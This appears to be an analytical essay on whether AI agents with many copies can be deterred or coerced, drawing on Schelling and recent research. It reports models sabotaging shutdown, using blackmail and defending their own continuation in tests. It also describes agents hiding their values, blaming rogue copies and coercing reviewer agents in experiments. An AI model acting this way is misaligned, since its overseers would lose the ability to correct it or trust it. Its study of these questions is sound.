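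An agent whose copies are easily replaced could likewise be hard to hurt but still able to hurt others. In the model, this would improve the worst settlement that anyone could impose on it. If A could keep 40 under attack instead of 10, B's threats would be much weaker, even though B had lost none of its weapons. The agent's resilience therefore weakens coercion by reducing the harm that others can inflict on it, though some losses may still hurt it.

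Resilience can also change with the opponent's plans. Slantchev, drawing on the political scientist Robert Pape, reports that North Vietnam became easier to coerce in 1972, when it switched from guerrilla fighting to conventional warfare. Its new operations were more vulnerable to American bombing than the old ones. An AI agent that began building factories or data centres might become easier to coerce for the same reason.

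### When neither agent can destroy the other

So far, the deterrer has mostly been a human institution, but it could also be another AI agent. Each agent might then have too many copies for the other to destroy. In nuclear strategy, one reason to attack early is the hope of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. This reason disappears if neither agent can disarm the other by attacking.

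*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a lecture page, gives a simple measure of the temptation to strike first. A country's penalty for waiting is the extra damage it suffers if the enemy attacks first than if it attacks first itself. The two countries' penalties multiplied together measure the instability. Suppose each of two agents could do 100 units of damage with a first strike and 90 after being hit. Each would suffer an extra 10 units by waiting, so the instability would be 100. If each could do only 10 after being hit, each penalty would be 90 and the instability would be 8,100.

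Stability between two agents that cannot be destroyed depends on whether each could still retaliate soon after an attack, which requires more than survival. Suppose an attack reduces an agent from 1,000 copies to ten. The agent has survived and may recover, but for a while it has only 1 percent of its copies to retaliate with. A rival that could exploit this interval would have a strong reason to strike first.

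Multiplying the penalties can also mislead when the agents are unequal. If only one of them would suffer by waiting, the product is zero, as if there were no danger. Kroenig and Trager (2015) reason in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that a first-strike advantage on one side is enough to tempt both, because the vulnerable side expects an attack and would rather strike first while it still can. An agent with copies all over the world could thus have an unstable relationship with a rival that runs in a single data centre.

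Removing the temptation to strike first may also make small attacks safer to launch. Kroenig and Trager trace this idea, later known as the stability-instability paradox, to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and to Glenn Snyder in 1965. Yamashita quotes a version by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which stability at the level of all-out nuclear war leaves each side relatively free to fight at lower levels. During the Cold War, American strategists worried that the Soviet Union would feel safe enough to invade Western Europe. Many wanted to tie a conventional war in Europe more closely to a nuclear one, so that starting the smaller war would seem more dangerous.

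In Kroenig and Trager's model, two states learn how much harm a conventional war would do them, and either can start one. If a war begins, both choose whether to launch a nuclear strike. When one side has a strong incentive to strike first, both can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. When neither side has that incentive, a sufficiently dissatisfied state can start a conventional war without expecting a nuclear one. The model has another equilibrium, in which any challenge would lead to nuclear war and so neither state makes one, but Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought limited conflicts.

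They also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. A military dispute was more than ten times as likely (a 950 percent increase) when the nuclear balance was stable than when it was unstable. This result rests on only 46 disputes among a handful of countries, and the disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The basic measure counted a balance as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which is only a rough guide to whether those weapons would have survived a first strike.

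For AI agents, the equivalent of a limited conventional war might be stealing computing time from a rival, corrupting some of its data or deleting a few of its copies. If an all-out conflict would badly harm both agents, the victim has little reason to start one over such a small attack, and the attacker knows this. The paradox applies only if that harm would be severe. If the agents had little to lose from an all-out conflict, they would have no strong reason to avoid large attacks either.

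Small attacks are also safe only if they don't escalate. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises into several kinds by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. No single model fits every crisis, so the stability-instability paradox should not be treated as a general law. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute over something neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war to obtain. The states may fight a conventional war over it, which could still become nuclear.

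This risk can make states more cautious, but Kroenig and Trager describe conditions in which it has the opposite effect. A stronger state may hold back for fear of escalation, which makes a limited fight more attractive to a weaker one. The same could happen between AI agents of unequal strength.

Agents that act through thousands of copies might find it difficult to control escalation. Schelling thought that the speed of nuclear war mattered more than the number of people it could kill, because a war that lasts only hours leaves little time for reflection or central control. Two agents could exchange many attacks in even less time. If some copies retaliated before the rest had agreed on a response, a minor theft could grow into a conflict that neither agent would have chosen. An agent that foresaw this might leave its rival's servers alone, even if it had nothing to fear from a limited reprisal.

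## What an agent with many copies can be made to lose

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a threat of pure damage fails against an unmanned vehicle, but such a threat can work against a self-driving car. Another driver can make the car give way by pulling out in front of it, because it will brake to avoid a collision. The car presumably feels nothing, but the threat still works because the car's choices depend on the damage a crash would cause.

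### Pain and preference

Coercion requires preferences that someone can frustrate, but it doesn't require suffering. Suffering is an experience that is bad for whoever has it. A preference here means only a pattern in an agent's choices, in which it gives up some things to get or keep others. Either can exist without the other. A patient who wakes during surgery, unable to move or speak, may be in agony, but nobody can coerce him because he has no choice to make. A chess program feels no pain, yet it moves its queen when an opponent threatens to capture it.

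In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) uses this thin sense of preference to discuss MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and wants to win. It almost certainly doesn't know that people can switch it off. An opponent can therefore change its next move by threatening its rook, but not by threatening to switch it off.

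In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) apply the same reasoning to legal penalties. A competent agent, conscious or not, will refrain from an act if the penalty would, on balance, set back its goal. Generous and colleagues, however, expect an uncontrolled AI to have motives unlike those of human adversaries, and conclude that it "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". Unfamiliar motives would make the right threat harder to find. But an agent that steals computing power or attacks a laboratory is trying to achieve something, and anyone who can set back that aim has a possible threat.

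The agent must also care about the future, because punishment comes after the act. Suppose it values each day at 90 percent of the day before. A loss of 100 that arrives in ten days then counts as 35 today. If it values each day at 99 percent of the day before, the same loss counts as 90. Patience makes an agent easier to deter, but one of Thornley's theorems implies that, under certain conditions, a more patient agent will also give up more now to stop people from shutting it down later.

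Thornley's theorems also allow for an agent that prefers to be shut down, which would try to get someone to press the button. Threatening this agent with shutdown would give it a reason to commit the act, because *h* would be negative in the deterrence condition.

### Three agents with a thousand copies

An AI agent with 1,000 copies might care only that at least one of them survives. Losing 999 copies wouldn't matter to it as long as the last one was safe, so a deterrer who couldn't reach the last copy would have nothing to threaten it with.

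But if an agent like this will survive whatever it does, it also has nothing to gain by stealing money or servers, and no motive to attack anyone. It becomes dangerous only when its survival is in doubt, because then it has a reason to protect its copies. Under the earlier growth formula, if defenders remove nine copies for every ten the agent makes, an agent with 1,000 copies has practically no chance of dying out. Cutting it to 100 copies raises the chance to only 0.003 percent, but cutting it to ten raises the chance to 35 percent. Moderate punishment would therefore not deter such an agent, but a threat to remove nearly all its copies might.

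Suppose an agent values the total work its copies do, measured in copy-days. It can gain 500 copy-days by stealing computing time. The theft is certain to succeed and uses no copy-days to attempt, but the agent has a 60 percent chance of being punished. If the punishment takes 100 copies down for ten days, it removes 1,000 copy-days of work. The expected loss is 600 copy-days, so the agent refrains. If the copies are running again in two days, the expected loss is only 120 copy-days, so the agent steals.

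| Copies taken down | Recovery time | Copy-days lost if punished | Expected loss | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 1,000 | 600 | refrains |
| 100 | 2 days | 200 | 120 | acts |
| 500 | 2 days | 1,000 | 600 | refrains |
| 1,000 | 18 hours | 750 | 450 | acts |

A deterrer can make up for a short recovery time by taking down more copies, but only up to a point. An agent that recovers from anything within 18 hours will commit this theft even if the punishment would stop all 1,000 copies at once. Deleting copies may also achieve very little, because an agent that still controls the machines can start new copies on them within minutes.

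These figures are for the case where all the copies come back together at the end of the recovery time. If 100 copies come back at a steady rate over ten days, the agent loses only half as much work, and the expected loss of 300 copy-days no longer deters it. Losing data as well as time makes the punishment more severe. Suppose the agent recovers in two days, but each of the 100 copies also loses a week of work that it hadn't backed up. The agent then loses 900 copy-days if punished, and the expected loss of 540 is enough to deter it. Regular backups would therefore make the agent harder to deter.

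Finally, an agent may want a particular outcome in the world, such as a railway between two cities. Anyone who can cancel the railway can hurt this agent without touching its copies, and making more copies doesn't protect it. But if the railway will be built regardless, the agent may not mind losing copies at all. Some aims are hard to use against an agent. If it wants a cure for a disease, people who threaten to block the cure are also threatening themselves. If it wanted to publish a mathematical proof and has already done so, nobody can undo that.

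Depending on what an agent values, a deterrer might threaten its computing power, its money or the people it acts for. The agent's behaviour may not reveal which of these it cares about. For example, an agent that wants to survive, one that wants to get work done and one that wants to promote a railway might all make copies of themselves and guard their servers, since copies and servers help with all three goals. An agent that expects threats also has a reason to conceal what it cares about.

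### One copy's loss and the whole agent's

The bombing of London in 1940 frightened Londoners but did not coerce Churchill. Schelling draws a similar distinction between soldiers and their commander in battle. Gunfire that makes soldiers drop their weapons and run coerces them, but it only leaves their commander short of troops.

Suppose the agent that values work sends one copy to steal a company's data, which would save the agent 20 copy-days. The company deletes any copy it catches, and it catches 60 percent of them. This copy would otherwise have worked for ten more days, and the agent can't replace it in that time. The agent gains 20 copy-days from the theft and expects to lose 6, so it goes ahead. A copy that cared only about its own continued operation would expect to lose 6 days and gain nothing, so it would refuse. The company's threat works only if the copy makes the decision and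 cares what happens to it.

A defender might therefore frustrate an agent it can't coerce by frightening individual copies into disobedience. But copies that put their own survival first no longer share the agent's aims, so they no longer belong to a single agent in the sense used here. An agent that writes its copies' instructions could also prevent this by giving them no reason to care about their own deletion.

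In Schelling's example of Verdun in 1916, the Germans may have wanted to use up French infantry as a military asset, or to make the loss of sons and husbands unbearable. If an agent values only the work its copies do, destroying copies can deprive it of that work but can't hurt it the way losing a son or husband hurts a family.

Copies may also be gone before anyone can punish them. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection. The copies consult several other AI systems, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

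Arbel and colleagues conclude that a penalty won't deter an AI wrongdoer if it falls on a different AI. This is a serious problem when the surviving copies merely run the same weights as the culprit, but less of one when they share its aims, because a loss to any of them then sets back those aims.

### What models act to avoid losing

Several experiments have tested what AI models will give up to avoid an unpleasant outcome. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but the instructions say that choosing 3 will also cause it a moment of pain. The researchers varied the stated intensity of the pain and ran each version 50 times on each of nine models.

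When the game used a numerical scale for pain, three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, mostly took the third point when the pain was mild and gave it up when the pain was severe. Two Google models avoided the pain however mild it was. With verbal descriptions, one model gave up the point for "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking it when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues don't regard the game as a test of whether a model can feel anything.

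*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with gemma-2-9b-it, a small model from Google. The model chose the painful option in only 2 of about 900 runs across all intensities. Models like this fit the deterrence condition badly, because a larger *h* makes almost no difference to what they do. They would be easy to deter, but just as easy for a blackmailer to manipulate.

Most of what a real deterrer could take from an AI agent does not involve pain. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) therefore replaced pain with less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. They also tested a reward, free time for the model to use as it liked. In 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six outcomes, the model's choices varied with the stated severity or size of the outcome, but the pattern amounted to a coherent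 preference in only 5. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

If a model dislikes shutdown only because it would miss later rounds of the game, it should mind less in the final round. Mikaelson and colleagues varied whether more rounds would follow, and the results didn't fit purely strategic play. Their evidence suggests that the models they tested had no stable set of things to lose. But each model answered with a single digit and only one or two points were at stake, so we can infer little from the game about what a model would do during a long task with real consequences.

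Other researchers find a pattern of activity inside a model, called a direction, that goes with descriptions of pain, and strengthen it while the model makes a choice. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used this method on three Qwen models to test whether they would act to make the state stop, comparing a real form of relief with a fake one. The researchers first had to retrain the models, which otherwise almost always replied that an AI doesn't experience pain.

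Results in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) make it harder to tell whether a model's choices are attempts to escape pain. In one set of trials on a model with 32 billion parameters, harmful choices rose from none in the control condition to at least 36 percent when the model's internal direction for pain was strengthened, and to at least 55 percent when a direction for sadness was strengthened. When relief would harm nobody, the pain direction made no detectable difference, which is odd if the model was trying to escape pain. Strengthening these directions may simply have weakened its restraint. The model also never reported pain in any of 1,212 trials with the pain direction. For deterrence, the change in its choices matters more than whether it reports pain, but a deterrer would need to know which losses cause that change.

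Tests of shutdown and replacement come closer to a real threat. Researchers typically give a model a task, let it learn that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and watch whether it interferes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that some models sabotaged shutdown procedures or used blackmail. Models also resisted more when they had been told that they would never run again, which is some evidence that they distinguish a pause from a permanent end.

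Models' resistance to shutdown in tests is weak evidence that they value their own survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that some models justified their actions by the organisation's interests, and that the scenarios often made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal. A model told to finish a set of problems may disable a shutdown script only because the script would stop it from finishing. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also notes that choosing to keep running doesn't establish a motive of self-preservation.

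What a model defends can also depend on the role it is given. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which models decide whether a company should upgrade its software. A model playing the system facing replacement tends to invent reasons why switching would be costly, but the same model dismisses equivalent costs when it plays the replacement. If a few words in the prompt can reverse what a model defends, a deterrer can't work out what an agent values from its weights alone.

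Training can strengthen an agent's attachment to its continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The training taught them to object that they would lose accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Most of this is in a copy's working data, so a good backup would preserve it.

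A penalty can also fail because it falls on the wrong behaviour. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, and in some versions they can also pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of AI agents by up to 2.3. AI agents that contributed more tended to attract more punishment, so the penalties gave them no reason to contribute generously.

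None of these experiments shows whether an agent with a thousand copies would change its plans to save one of them. In the shutdown tests, the model that makes the decision is also the one that faces the loss. If it resists, that may show what one copy will do to keep running.

### Whether to give agents something to lose

If AI agents have few stable concerns of their own, the penalties that people use on one another may not work on them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) doubts that fines or confinement would deter AI agents, since they don't by default value money or freedom. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that a penalty can deter a robot only if its cost "is encoded in the algorithm". He adds that many failures come from incompetence rather than bad motives. A customer service agent that misstates a refund policy because the case is unfamiliar won't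 do better under threat.

Kolt warns that building the missing concerns into an agent to make it easier to punish could backfire, because those concerns could also make it more likely to misbehave. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider a more dangerous kind of system, a human-level AI with goals of its own. Under current law, a company owns its AI systems. If one system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company has good reason to switch the first one off. An AI that expects this has little to lose by misbehaving, so the threat of further penalties does little to deter it. Humans and AI systems are then in a prisoner's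 dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and any gain it gave one side would be a loss to the other. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Over many such deals, both sides would eventually gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

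Their reasoning also applies to an agent that nobody can switch off, provided people can still take its assets. Suppose the assets are worth 1,000 to the agent, and it expects a 95 percent chance that people will seize them however it behaves. A threat to seize them with certainty if it breaks the law then adds only 50 to its expected loss. If secure property rights reduced the chance of seizure to 10 percent for an agent that obeys the law, the same threat would add 900. The agent becomes easier to deter because it is more likely to keep its property if it obeys the law.

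Kolt is partly discussing different agents from Salib and Goldstein. Kolt is mainly concerned with commercial assistants, which an owner can usually switch off. Giving these assistants a concern for themselves would create a danger that may not exist yet. Salib and Goldstein assume that the danger already exists. Arbel and colleagues offer a way to connect the two arguments. They propose corporations, run by AI agents and owned by humans, that would hold the money and computing power the agents need. Almost any goal requires such resources, so nobody would have to program an agent to value money for its own sake. A fine would deter the agent by leaving it less to spend on its goal.

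This addresses Kolt's doubt better than his warning, because an agent that needs money for its goals has a reason to protect that money from everyone, including its owner, even if nobody designed it to. Kolt mentions research suggesting that agents could also develop a tendency to resist shutdown without being designed to.

A fine can also become a price for breaking a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a well-known study in which daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as payment for permission. An agent that stood to gain 500 copy-days from a theft would treat a fine of 400 copy-days the same way, even if it were certain to be fined.

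*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests penalties that don't rely on property. People could restrict an AI agent's capabilities, exclude it from the networks where it deals with other agents, or, if it is a learning agent, lower the reward it receives after misconduct. A lower reward may change the agent's behaviour even if the agent never feared the penalty, but that is retraining, not deterrence. Exclusion can deter any agent that needs trading partners, but an agent with many copies may be able to return under another name.

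Property is easier to seize when someone within the law's reach holds it. Wealth gives an agent something to lose, but it also lets the agent rent more servers, keep better backups and recover faster from an attack, which can weaken other punishments. A deterrer would therefore prefer the agent's wealth to be in an account that a court can freeze within an hour, before the agent can spend it on machines abroad.

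## Whether threats against such an agent are believed and obeyed

A court that can freeze an agent's account within an hour has the means to hurt it. But the agent will hold back only if it knows which act would bring the freeze, believes the court will go through with it, and believes it can keep its money by behaving. Schelling discusses these conditions for states in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Several of the difficulties he describes get worse when the opponent is an agent with a thousand copies.

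### Which copies heard the warning, and which ones acted

In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats tried to explain to Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate in a dispute over oil. They apparently couldn't tell whether he understood. Schelling concludes that a threat is useless against someone who "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself".

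Some copies of an agent may receive a warning that others don't. If 50 of its 1,000 copies are running from a backup that predates the warning, the threat can't influence those 50. The agent normally has a reason to pass the warning on, because it will bear the punishment. But it may gain from keeping a few copies ignorant, since it can then claim that they acted without its authority.

States have long used the same excuse. Schelling describes how a country tests a commitment by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident, and if nobody objects, it goes further next time. He calls this "salami tactics". An agent with a thousand copies could blame a different copy each time. One of his countermeasures is to occasionally react harshly to a small trespass, without warning, so that no trespass looks entirely safe.

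The deterrer also has to connect the act with the right agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a decoy computer system that attracts attackers. A defender tries to infer from their network requests and commands which AI model is behind an attack and which harness connects the model to its tools. Some attacking agents have instructions to give a false name for their model. Even a correct identification would only narrow the search to everyone who runs that model with that harness, which could be thousands of unrelated users for a popular open-weight model.

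The deterrer can punish the agent through any copy that shares its aims, but it must know which agent to punish. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent refrains from a theft when stealing would raise its expected punishment by more than 45. A 60 percent chance of losing 100 would deter it if it faced no punishment for behaving. But if it had a 20 percent chance of being punished for somebody else's theft even when it stole nothing, stealing would raise its expected punishment by only 40, so it would steal. If *q*₀ is the chance of punishment for an agent that behaves, the expected punishment that deters theft is (*q* − *q*₀)·*h*.

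Compellence also makes it harder to specify what the agent must do. Schelling points out that "stop where you are" is a simple order, while "go back" raises the question of how far. A hospital that orders an agent off its servers has to decide whether the order covers dormant copies and stolen passwords, and set a deadline. It then has to check that the agent has complied, which is difficult because the agent can show that a particular copy has left but would struggle to show that none remains.

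### The cost of harm that has to be renewed

People believe some threats without any persuasion, while others have to be made credible. Schelling drew the rough line between the two at the national border. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Likewise, an agent will readily believe that a company would cut it off for raiding the company's own payroll, but it may doubt that the company would join an expensive shutdown because the agent had raided someone else's.

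A threat of punishment can deter no matter how much carrying it out would hurt the punisher, as long as the target believes it. In Schelling's example, a pedestrian deters a truck by walking in front of it. But the harm to the punisher gives the target a reason to doubt the threat, and punishing an agent that cannot be destroyed may hurt the punisher more than it first appears.

Suppose the agent can steal 500 copy-days of computing time, with a 60 percent chance of punishment. If a company takes down 100 copies and the agent restores them in two days, the agent loses 200 copy-days. Five such rounds would take away 1,000 copy-days, so the expected loss would be 600, enough to deter the theft. If the agent expects the company to give up after four rounds, the expected loss is 480 and the theft is worthwhile. The threat therefore works only if the agent is confident enough that the company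 will carry out the fifth round.

Suppose each round of punishment costs the company 30 in staff time and disrupted service, or 150 for all five. The theft is already over by then, so the company gains from punishing only if doing so prevents later thefts that would have cost it more than 150. Destroying the agent for the same 150 would end all its thefts, but temporary harm prevents later thefts only if the agent expects the company to punish it again next time.

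A deterrent threat that works takes almost no effort to maintain, because the company never has to carry it out. Compellence takes more effort, because the company usually has to keep inflicting harm until the other side complies. Schelling adds that the punisher must be able to tolerate the punishment for that long too. An agent that can restore its copies indefinitely may try to hold out longer than the company can.

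It is usually easier to keep withholding something than to keep up an attack. In 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it left. A cloud company can similarly refuse for years to rent servers to an agent. But the French depended entirely on American supplies, while an agent may be able to rent from other companies.

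A punisher can also make a threat more believable by giving up the chance to back down. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it so the enemy knows the army will have to fight. A cloud company could install software that closes an agent's accounts whenever it detects a breach, and give no manager the power to stop it. The agent would then have the last chance to avoid the harm. Schelling notes that the damage threatened by such a tripwire can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because the damage doesn't happen if the threat works. That reasoning assumes that nobody triggers the tripwire by accident.

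### Promises on behalf of a thousand copies

Suppose an agent agrees to stay out of a hospital's network for a year, and each of its 1,000 copies has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 37 percent. A tripwire that responds to any breach would therefore probably punish an agent that was trying to comply, and an agent that foresees this has much less reason to try.

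If the hospital overlooks up to three breaches, the chance that the agent gets through the year unpunished rises to 98 percent. But the agent can then commit a breach or two on purpose and blame faulty copies, although each deliberate breach leaves less room for accidents. The hospital has to choose between punishing honest mistakes and inviting salami tactics. This choice gets harder as the number of copies grows.

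One copy's promise binds the others only if something makes them keep it. Copies can learn of the promise through shared instructions or notes, and an agent that wants to be trusted has a reason to stop any copy that ignores the promise. An outsider can't easily tell whether the copy making the promise speaks for the rest, but could ask for a deposit that the agent would lose if any copy broke the agreement. Nobody would then need to know which copy made the promise, though someone would still have to show that the copy that broke it belonged to the agent.

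Besides making a threat, the deterrer has to make a believable promise not to carry it out if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken addition "and if you stop, I won't". Schelling recalls warning one of his children that bad behaviour would make him angry, and another child pointing out that "Daddy's mad already". In deterrence, the promise is confirmed each day the target holds back and nothing happens to it. Compellence requires the target to give something up before it finds out whether a second demand will follow.

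An agent with copies in many countries would need such promises from many separate parties, because none of them can promise on behalf of the others. A bank may agree to leave the agent's account alone while a government seizes its servers and a rival agent deletes its copies. If the deterrer is itself an agent with a thousand copies, it also has to persuade its opponent that every copy will keep the promise.

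In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines the closely related problem of how people could credibly promise to reward an AI for cooperating. They would have to ensure that the reward will come, then give the AI enough evidence that it will. He thinks providing the evidence is easier, because a capable AI will be good at judging whether a promise is sound. He is more confident about rewards that people can deliver soon than about distant ones, since nobody has much control over the distant future.

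As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic once offered to deploy a model, with at least three-fifths of its time spent on coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal, and didn't follow through. Broken promises can have lasting effects. When Rome looked for allies in Spain against Carthage, the Volciani refused because Rome had recently left the Spanish town of Saguntum to its destruction. They advised the Romans to look for friends where no one had heard of Saguntum. Later AI models may well learn about broken promises to earlier ones from their training text.

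### Ignoring threats

An agent may understand a threat and still have a policy of ignoring it. Suppose a blackmailer gains 100 if the agent gives in, and spends 25 on carrying out the threat if it doesn't. The threat is worth making only if the agent gives in more than 20 percent of the time. An agent that never gives in should therefore receive no such threats, as long as blackmailers know its policy.

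Having many copies could help the agent resist threats, because it can put the same policy in every copy's instructions. It could also let outsiders test a few copies and see that threats fail. But anyone who obtains the model and its instructions can run private copies and try different threats until one works. That threat would probably also work on many of the agent's own copies.

A policy of ignoring threats protects the agent only from people who would drop their threats once they saw that threats were useless. It doesn't protect the agent from a rule that applies to everyone. A court that fines all thieves won't stop because one agent ignores fines. If a theft is worth 500 to the agent and the agent is certain to be fined 600, it loses 100 each time it steals.

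Trouble also follows if both sides commit themselves. If a government has bound itself to punish and an agent has bound itself to ignore punishment, the government will carry out its threats without changing the agent's behavior. Both sides lose each time, and if the government can't destroy the agent, the punishments may continue until one side abandons its commitment.

### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

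An agent can instead respond to threats in the usual way but get threateners to target something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a business dispute. An AI agent makes decisions for Bob. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, she wastes her money and Bob's business suffers.

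Bob can reduce the danger by giving his agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal. He might tell it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The new threat is as likely to get her what she wants and costs her the same to carry out, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But Alice might not notice the surrogate goal, and she would then make the original threat to an agent that is more likely to refuse it.

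Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burned money. If she thinks it is pretending, she will go back to the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, whereas a commitment to ignore all threats would. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong her bargaining position is, which he would need to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

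The researchers tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount. The model could only give in or refuse. A method succeeded to the extent that the model responded to the threat to burn money as it would have to the ordinary threat.

They compared four methods:

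- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and give examples of how to tell the different kinds of threat apart.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer the harmless threat with whatever it would have answered to the ordinary one.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
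- **Three steps with a trained translator.** A model with extra training does the translation.

Separate conversations matter because a model that knows the money is only a stand-in might reason that its owner is in no real danger, and refuse. In the three-step methods, the model that decides sees only an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method did about equally well, and both did much better than simple prompting. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, such as a model trying to prevent money from being burned when nobody has made a threat. The three-step method did best here, because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects in some tests. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and a choice between two answers is much simpler than a real negotiation.

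If a surrogate goal works as intended, an indestructible agent is just as easy to deter as before, and nobody has to do real damage when deterrence fails. But deleting copies also shrinks the agent for a while, which burning money doesn't do, so a defender who values that effect will prefer the original threat. The defender would also have to trust that all the copies care about the surrogate, when the agent would gain by only pretending that they do. If they didn't care, the agent could steal undeterred while its victims burned their own money in retaliation.

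### Whether people should threaten AI agents

Carlsmith thinks people should be very wary of deterring AI systems by threatening to punish them, even if such threats would work. He has moral and practical objections.

The moral objection starts from the possibility that AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. People already create these systems and control their motives and options. Carlsmith finds it especially disturbing to threaten them as well, above all if they have no fair way to decline to take part. He thinks punishment should at least meet the standards people accept for one another, which means it should be limited, humane and proportionate, even where something harsher would deter better. The history of human criminal justice makes him doubt that these standards are high enough.

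Carlsmith's practical objection holds even if AI systems have no moral standing. Someone who carries out a threat uses resources to make another agent worse off when this serves no other purpose. He considers such conflicts between powerful agents basically the worst way the future could go, because so many parties could end up with outcomes they hate. He therefore thinks people should avoid being the first to introduce threats into their relations with AI systems, though he admits that the game theory gets complicated.

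A natural reply is that some sanctions will follow even if nobody threatens them in order to deter the agent. A bank whose money an agent has stolen will try to recover it, and a cloud company will close the account the agent used. Both steps set back the agent's aims, so an agent that foresees them may hold back.

Carlsmith's definition of a threat excludes much of this. He objects to actions that people take only or mainly because the AI doesn't want them to. Retraining an AI after bad behaviour need not count, since its purpose may be to correct the behaviour. He also objects less to people withholding a benefit they had offered in return for cooperation. Hurting a plumber for trying to steal from you is different from no longer paying him, although Carlsmith concedes that the line can be hard to draw.

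The disagreement is therefore mainly about harm beyond what protection, repair or the end of a bargain requires. The practical objection to such harm is stronger when the agent cannot be destroyed, because the punisher would have to keep renewing the harm and the surviving copies could learn to do the same in return. But a thief that loses only what it stole has risked very little. If investigators catch it half the time and take back the proceeds, it still gains on average unless the attempt itself uses a lot of resources. A society that accepted Carlsmith's objections in full would also have to reward cooperation or make theft harder.

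### Threats between AI agents in office tasks

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond to pressure from other AI agents. In three of its settings, one agent reviews another's submission for approval, and the submission has a fault that should lead to rejection. The reviewer checks a company's plan against data protection rules, software for security flaws, or a scientific report against the methods its authors had promised to use. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiate a meeting time for the people they represent.

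The researchers told the first agent to get its way by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without such an instruction. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person's career or finances at risk. The reviewer could see these consequences in system alerts, which showed that the first agent could carry out its threats.

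They measured the effect in two ways. One estimate uses only the runs in which the agent attempted the method it was given and broke none of its other instructions. The other uses every run with the instruction, including those in which the agent refused to follow it. The table gives the rise in approvals, in percentage points, across the three review settings, followed by the results of the scheduling negotiations.

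| Method | Rise in approvals when attempted | Rise in approvals when assigned | Won its preferred meeting time | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
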